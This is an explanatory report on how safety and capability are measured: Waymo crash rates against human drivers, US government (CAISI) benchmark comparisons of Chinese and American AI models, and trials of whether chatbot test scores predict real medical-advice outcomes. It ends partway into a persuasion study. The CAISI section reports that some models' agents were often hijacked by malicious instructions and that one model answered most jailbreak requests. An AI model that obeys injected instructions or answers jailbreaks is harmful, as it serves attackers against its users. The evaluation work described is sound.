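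Before the $1,000 threshold was introduced in 2025, companies had to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight. The change brings the record closer to what human drivers report to the police, but it makes the years before and after hard to compare. A gentle bump may no longer count if another driver hits a stationary self-driving car, but it still counts if the self-driving car caused it. The share of minor reports in which the self-driving car hit something could therefore rise even if its driving doesn't change.

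The amendment also removed most duplicate reports. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that 1,692 records on highly automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 incidents. Parent companies and test drivers' employers had been reporting the same crashes as the car companies.

The order still does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it drives many more miles. Waymo's record shows how misleading raw counts can be. By the IIHS researchers' count, its driverless cars had 16 crashes serious enough to report to the police in 2023 and 47 in 2024. But its mileage rose from 9.1 million to 40 million,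 so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. (With only 16 crashes in the first year, the fall could be due to chance.)

Crash counts for Level 2 driver assistance systems also depend on how many crashes the manufacturer learns about. Owners drive most of these cars, so a manufacturer may never hear of a crash if its cars don't transmit crash data. A manufacturer that monitors its cars closely will report more crashes and may look worse.

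Without mileage data, researchers can still compare types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes at each company filing reports on automated driving systems with the mix among human drivers. This can show that one kind of crash makes up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but not whether the company crashes often. For example, a company that eliminated every kind of crash but one would have 100% of its crashes in that category. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and location. California now collects mileage from driverless services, but there is no national equivalent.

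### What the comparisons found

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so nearly all comparisons with human drivers are about Waymo, and its own staff or partners produced most of them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

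The IIHS study is the most useful outside check. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Three researchers read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They included doubtful cases, which raises Waymo's crash count.

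| Source and outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% (−75% to −60%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% (−89% to −68%) |
| Waymo: any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% (−85% to −79%) |
| Waymo: airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% (−85% to −77%) |
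| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% (−99% to −85%) |

One can calculate the intervals for Waymo's own results from its crash counts by treating the human rate as exactly known. These intervals cover only random error, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Such comparisons often mistakenly use the national rate of crashes instead of the rate of crashed vehicles, which makes driverless cars look worse than they are. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. RAND's figure of 190 per 100 million miles is a rate of crashes, not crashed vehicles.

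Only the analysis in the IIHS study is independent. The mileage figures came from Waymo, and the companies wrote the crash descriptions, nearly all of which had parts blacked out. Two of the study's three authors had written a checklist for this kind of research with several Waymo researchers. None of this suggests that they favoured Waymo, but they could not have detected a crash that it failed to report. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise in 2024 because Cruise had not fully reported the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

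Insurance claims are a different kind of check because they begin when someone asks for compensation. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to people driving recent cars with modern safety features. The age of the cars people drive therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

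### Crashes that people never report

NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are not reported to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, that rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury, where the reductions are at least as large.

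The IIHS researchers avoided estimating unreported crashes by leaving out incidents that they judged, subjectively, people would probably not report. They counted 64 reportable Waymo crashes and excluded 308 others as too minor. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes. Waymo would therefore only match human drivers if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 crashes, or 45% of those they left out. Under-reporting can change the size of Waymo's advantage, but it is very unlikely to account for all of it.

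### Different streets, hours and passengers

Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the IIHS study period, so the researchers removed motorway crashes and miles from the human data. They did not adjust for the mix of cities, although Los Angeles accounted for 41% of the human miles and only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

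Differences within a city are harder to account for. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same county and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This is reasonable, since busy central streets have more crashes, but it has a large effect in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but its crash rate would be only 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The second comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because the company counts minor injuries that the IIHS would have left out. Waymo's crash rate is lower than either benchmark, but the 90% figure depends heavily on which one is used.

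Neither analysis adjusts for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than human drivers do, the missing adjustment makes them look worse.

Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Waymo answers that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can explain only part of the reduction.

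These adjustments do not help predict results in places or conditions that the data leave out. The cities in Waymo's figures have little snow, and its published comparison still excludes motorways. In Austin, the IIHS found a slightly higher crash rate than for human drivers, but that rate was based on only two crashes. The results also cannot be applied to other companies, and those with poor records have little reason to publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Cruise had 41 crashes in driverless operation that the researchers thought people might have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a rate without its mileage.

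### Software that changes during the count

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. The company says that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent versions carry the most weight because its mileage has grown so quickly. The second point is right, since Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and drove more than a third of the 271.3 million total in the following six months.

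But the total can't show whether the latest update is safe. Suppose a new version has driven 10 million miles, which takes the fleet about two and a half weeks at that pace. Human drivers would have about two crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance. A version no better than a human driver would still have no such crashes about 12% of the time, so a clean record would not be strong evidence that the version is safer than a human driver.

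A software fault can also affect every car at once, whereas one driver's mistake does not make other drivers more likely to repeat it. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they do not account for an update that causes many similar crashes in a few days. Waymo relies on simulation and other tests to check each version before release. This is sensible, but outsiders have to trust the company's tests of the version currently on the road.

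### Deaths and people at particular risk

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had driven almost 275 million miles, the minimum set by RAND. Waymo says this is still too few to report a separate result for deaths, which it groups with serious injuries.

In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one involvement in the 50 million Waymo miles that the IIHS studied. Waymo had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

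Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. The difference from six would be statistically significant only if at most one of those three was fatal. The objection that there are too few deaths to judge therefore still holds, although it may not for long if Waymo keeps driving at its present pace.

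A lower total would also not show who bears the remaining risk. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman (2025) argued that net failure rates miss problems such as risk transfer and negligent driving. For example, a fleet could injure fewer people overall but more cyclists. The IIHS study could not rule this out. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists, based on three crashes, was 19% higher than human drivers', with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger dataset is much more reassuring, with nine injury crashes involving cyclists where human drivers would have had 65, and seven involving pedestrians where they would have had 93.

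Negligence is a separate matter, because people don't accept a good driving record as an excuse for running a red light. In 2026, federal investigators opened a case after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Investigators can't tell from a fleet's average crash rate whether a careful driver would have avoided that child.

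## US government comparisons of Chinese and American AI models

General-purpose AI models have no single performance measure comparable to crashes per million miles for cars, because people use the same model to write software, answer medical questions and solve equations. Testers mostly give competing models the same benchmarks and compare the scores. The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also tests face recognition software.

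CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Its tasks include assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership, while also measuring the gap between American companies and their main rivals.

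### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model led on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
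| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
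| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |

An agent is a model that carries out tasks for a user, and an attacker hijacks it by feeding it instructions that divert it from those tasks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted. The security results give some support to his claim about foreign AI, at least for anyone building agents on these models.

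In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading US models. The gap varied greatly by task. Kimi scored 93.1% on a set of competition maths problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark, where GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

Kimi agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Any single figure for its political content therefore depends on the mix of languages tested. The test also measures agreement only with the Party's talking points, so repeating the US government's would not affect a model's score.

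### Two months behind or eight

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out, meaning the testers keep the tasks private so developers cannot train models on them.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
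| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles; held out) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
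| SMT 2025 (maths) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but that it performed much like GPT-5 and trailed the US frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek had reported that V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI's results partly support DeepSeek. V4 and Opus 4.6 perform about equally on the last six benchmarks in the table, averaging 87.8% and 87.2%, but V4 averages only 41% on the first three, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6. The disagreement over whether V4 is two months behind or eight is therefore mostly about how much weight to give those three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek had featured in its report.

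### How item response theory produces a score

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an unknown ability θ, a task has an unknown difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, so

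score = difficulty + 400 × log₁₀(odds of success)

Suppose model A attempts 100 tasks of difficulty 800 and solves 76. Its odds of success are 76 to 24, or about 3.2, so the method scores it 200 points above the tasks, at 1,000. Model B attempts 100 harder tasks, of difficulty 1,200, and solves 24. Its odds are about 0.32, so it scores 200 points below those tasks, also at 1,000. The two models get the same score although A solved about three times as many tasks.

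Nobody knows the tasks' difficulties beforehand, so CAISI estimates them together with the models' abilities by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. IRT can therefore help compare models that were tested on different sets of tasks, as long as enough models have attempted tasks from both sets.

The method also explains why V4 can be close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind it elsewhere. With V4 at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, the formula predicts success rates of 97% and 99.8% on an easy task of difficulty 200, but 24% and 82% on a task of difficulty 1,000. This is a good reason for CAISI to rely more on difficult benchmarks.

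CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory, in which tasks differ only in difficulty, so a model with a higher score should be more likely to solve each task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4, which implies about three times the odds of success on each task, yet V4 did better on four of the nine benchmarks. Some of those leads are small enough to be due to chance, but V4 was ahead on all three maths tests. A single score can't represent a model that is relatively strong in maths and weak in hacking.

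CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, however many benchmarks represent it. The hacking and abstract-puzzle benchmarks therefore get a fifth of the weight each and PortBench gets a tenth, so half the total weight falls on the three of the nine benchmarks where V4 trailed most. CAISI also ran V4 on only some of the hacking tasks and used IRT to estimate the rest of that score.

CAISI chose the simple version because it is easy to use and predicts results well. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were designed for. For instance, a school exam may have thousands of candidates, whereas CAISI had 35 models, many of them successive versions from the same companies.

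### From a score to a number of months

CAISI estimates how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by plotting each country's successive best models by release date and fitting a straight line to each series. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is how long ago the US frontier was at the Chinese frontier's current level.

Three models are enough for a rough estimate of how far V4 was behind the US frontier. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and CAISI judged it similar to V4, so GPT-5's score was about 800. GPT-5.5 came out in late April 2026, a day before V4, and scored 1,260. The US frontier therefore gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 points a month. V4 was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which at that rate is a lag of about 8.5 months.

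V4's score has a 95% confidence interval of 28 points either way, equivalent to only about half a month at that pace. The interval covers random error but not the choice of tests, which can shift the result much more. On six of the benchmarks, V4 and Opus 4.6 averaged about the same. If V4 had matched Opus 4.6 overall, it would have been less than three months behind.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported CAISI's finding of an eight-month lag as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. A lag measured at one date can't show that, because it might have been longer earlier. The blog post *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, used approximate values read from CAISI's chart and found that the American and Chinese lines rose at about the same rate.

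CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), suggested the opposite. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. But CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had done badly, and added a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench. On the eight benchmarks that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 led V4 by seven points on the hacking puzzles and by no more than about two points on five others, and trailed on two. These differences seem too small for four months of progress, so the change of tests probably accounts for part of the improvement.

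### Secret tasks that nobody else can check

Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, objected to the 2025 DeepSeek study that CAISI had chosen the benchmarks, their weights and the US models, and that such choices shape the conclusions. In the V4 report, CAISI answered that it had committed itself to its set of benchmarks beforehand and had not chosen them by their results. This rules out discarding the tests on which V4 did well, although it doesn't establish that the set was a balanced one. (One of the report's charts does select by result: it shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose beside those on which V4 lagged.)

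Published test questions and answers can end up in a model's training data, and developers can also tune a model to do well on a known test. The model may then score highly without being able to solve new problems of the same kind. Keeping tasks secret is meant to prevent this, which is why CAISI calls its two held-out benchmarks "uncontaminated".

Some evidence suggests that the choice of benchmark affects how models compare. Z.ai ranked its GLM-5.2 model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The research group Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks their developers may tune them more for public tests.

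But PortBench, besides being private, may be harder than the public SWE-Bench Verified or require longer stretches of independent work. And the hacking benchmark on which V4 scored 39 points below GPT-5.5 is public. To separate the effect of leaked answers from that of harder tasks, a tester could write equally difficult private versions of public questions. If V4's score then fell much further than its rivals', training on the public questions would be the likely cause.

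Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The programs that grade PortBench might reject some correct answers, or its tasks might favour programming languages that US models handle better. DeepSeek can't check either possibility. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description, but its July report still described the benchmark in two sentences.

CAISI's private test tasks are also better protected from Chinese companies than from American ones. CAISI says it ran the Chinese models on servers it rented but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. DeepSeek and Z.ai therefore never received the tasks, while the tasks given to the US models passed through servers outside CAISI's control. Nothing suggests that anyone kept or used them, and contracts may forbid it.

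Testers can compromise between publishing everything and asking people to trust them. An independent foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so other testers can run the same benchmark without making it public. CAISI could also release PortBench tasks once it has replaced them. A second tester with its own secret tasks provides a different kind of check, because the two sets are unlikely to contain the same mistake.

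### Which US models, and with which settings

To compare V4's cost with that of a similar US model, CAISI excluded US models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a short piece of text, the unit by which companies charge). Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run, and PortBench because the cost method couldn't handle its scoring.

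The two models' overall scores of 800 and 749 suggest that GPT-5.4 mini was a reasonable match for V4. But excluding expensive US models also excludes the comparisons in which V4 looks cheapest. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes one such comparison. It found that V4 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, V4 cost $0.28 on average and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at advertised prices. V4 was therefore 98% cheaper than Opus 4.5 on those tasks, although it sometimes cost more than GPT-5.4 mini in CAISI's comparison. A buyer looking for the cheapest adequate model needs CAISI's comparison, but the British one would be more informative for a buyer already paying for Opus 4.5.

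In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which appears to be CAISI's most recent comparison of Chinese and US models. Kimi K3 scored about 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) noted that the top US models averaged 76.2% but that the institutes did not identify them. The best score in CAISI's report two weeks earlier was 57.2%, by Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Unless the settings had changed, the new group must have included a stronger model, and readers could not tell whether the public had access to it.

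Kimi K3 clearly trailed the leading US models on this test. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while they did so in 20 on average. By the rule of three, Kimi's true success rate on such tasks is unlikely to exceed about 7%. But all 41 tasks involve flaws in one component of the Chrome browser, so they are a narrow basis for the overall hacking score the institutes calculated from them. The institutes gave that score a wider uncertainty interval and called the assessment preliminary. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

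CAISI gives every model the same general-purpose agent software and the same token limit. This can still favour some models, because a model may work better with software built for it or need more tokens to reach an answer. UK AISI conceded that its own tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, since it had not adjusted its set-up to maximise their performance. When it allowed 20 times as many tokens on a larger set of tasks, however, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

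CAISI tried to be fair to the Chinese developers by using their recommended settings and reproducing some of their published results to check that it was running the models properly. For GLM-5.2's maths tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. That is more than the difference between most of the models on those tests, so the wording of a prompt could have changed the ranking.

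CAISI's treatment of safeguards is harder to defend as a comparison. US companies add filters that block dangerous requests before or after the model handles them. For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of the US models with these filters off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. For the security tests, it used versions with the filters on. The Chinese models had no such filters in either set of tests, which matches how they would run on a user's own computer. Each choice has a good reason, but the US models benefit in both sets of results, and ordinary customers cannot buy a version that is as capable as the first set indicates and as safe as the second. The effect is probably largest in hacking, which the filters are meant to block, and negligible in mathematics.

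### A tester with a side

CAISI's position gives it a reason to find American models ahead, but judging by its published results, it doesn't seem to suppress unwelcome findings. It reported that V4 was often cheaper than the closest US model, that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, and that none of the publicly available attacks it tried had hijacked GLM-5.2. The government's interest is easier to see in what CAISI measures, such as Communist Party narratives, and in how officials present the results, as in Lutnick's statement, which went well beyond the measurements.

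A company that picks its own benchmarks has at least as much reason to choose flattering ones as a rival government does. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, the British and American institutes found the model far behind at hacking.

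### Other estimates of the gap

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index so that models tested on different tasks can be compared on one scale. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For January to May 2026, it compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This roughly matches the earlier comparison, since Chinese companies made most of the leading open-weight models.

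| Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, five domains | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, four domains | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |

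The two figures for early 2026, four months and six months, come from the same data. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open-weight model as caught up when the closed model is not significantly better, meaning that the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of recalculations on resampled data. That test favors the open-weight model, and the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must be higher. A third method compares the average gap in early 2026, which was eight points, with the frontier's rate of improvement, which Epoch AI found to be about 14 points a year. This gives a lag of about seven months.

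Epoch's estimate of a seven-month gap is close to CAISI's eight, so CAISI's result is probably not mainly due to national bias. The remaining difference may come from CAISI's held-out tests, since Epoch acknowledges that relying on public benchmarks could make its own estimate too small. On hacking, the British and American institutes both found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Although the UK is an American ally, its institute used its own tasks.

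Some estimates measure the gap in percentages instead of months. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the performance gap fell to 6% in June 2026, from 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. A percentage gap shrinks automatically as both sides approach full marks. On CAISI's three maths tests, for example, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by only two percentage points on average, although the same evaluation put it eight months behind overall.

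Estimates from late 2026 still differ. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's new model had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, estimated that these models lag by two to five months. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and other pressures could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

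All the estimates based on release dates also miss unreleased models. As Epoch AI points out, leading US companies do not always release their most capable systems, so the gap between the laboratories may be wider than the gap between their products. Unreleased models matter to a government trying to find out how far ahead its country's research is, though not to a business choosing a model to use.

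## Whether AI test scores predict performance in use

CAISI and most other testers measure a model working alone. People mostly use models in conversation, where they decide what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to follow. A model's score predicts how well users will do only if little goes wrong at either step. Researchers have begun to check this by testing the same models with and without users.

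### Medical advice with and without a patient

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the University of Oxford ran with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

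The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth, a control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
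|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

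Much of the models' knowledge went unused, partly because participants left out relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more later. Participants also had trouble recognising good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct. Participants therefore did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

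The control group did better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action.

Cheaper tests would not have predicted this. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases they scored over 80% on questions about a condition while participants scored under 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios they found hard were not the ones that real people found hard. (Ten scenarios are too few to measure that relationship precisely.)

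The trial's 2,400 answers concern only ten illnesses, all fairly common, which also limits the main result. People may already know something about a common illness, so a chatbot could be more useful for a rare one. Participants were also imagining their symptoms. A real patient would be more worried, but could answer a follow-up question that the written scenario did not cover.

The models tested date from 2024, and current ones have more medical knowledge. That alone would not help users much, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. A newer model would also have to be better at asking users questions and at making its most important advice stand out. Current models may well be better at both, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the public using a 2026 model.

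Two other trials may provide more evidence. The registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but the university does not appear to have published the results. The trial compares a search engine with a chatbot, which a second entry identifies as DeepSeek. In Pakistan, Lahore University of Management Sciences is recruiting people for *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, which will test whether a more structured interface prevents the failures seen with ordinary chatbots.

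Most tests of newer models still do not involve patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems. All three sometimes recommended less urgent care than was needed, and the study limits its findings to the prompts and interfaces it tested.

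### The format of the answer

A dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, closely resembles the one over captions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the product on 60 written cases in 16 variations each and reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use, because users are expected to ask follow-up questions and add context.

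Unlike ordinary use, the test made the model choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this affected the results in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In their first study, they gave five models an asthma emergency 25 times with lettered answers and 25 times with answers in the model's own words. With lettered answers, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in four runs, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in their own words. The other two models, both Claude, recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

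The second study weighs against OpenAI's position, although the result above appears to support it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models on the 60 original cases, rewritten as a patient might describe them. When the models answered in free text, they were right 78.7% of the time, slightly less than the 81.8% they achieved in the original format. Their accuracy was highest, at 84.4%, when they read the patient's wording but answered with a letter. On the four cases used for the emergency figure, under-triage rose from 17% to 50% with free-text answers.

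All the free-text answers in that 50% advised the patient to be seen the same day, but the scorers had to record this as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the next more urgent option was "now". A few hours' delay can be dangerous in a severe asthma attack, so these answers may still have been wrong, though they were much better than telling the patient to wait two days. Many also told the patient to check for something and seek emergency care if it was present, but a test that ends after one message can't measure whether the patient would have checked.

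The original figure of 52% is also less precise than 960 responses suggest. It comes from 33 failures in 64 responses, which were 16 variations on each of four cases, covering two illnesses. As with the captioning scripts, more variations of the same cases do little to show how the product would handle other emergencies.

OpenAI correctly objected that the test differs from ordinary use, but this difference does not show that the product does better in use. The Oxford trial gives some reason to expect it to do worse, because patients leave out information.

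### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

Governments worry that AI could change political opinions on a large scale. The UK AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI with skilled human persuaders in a study first released in June 2026. The study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 people.

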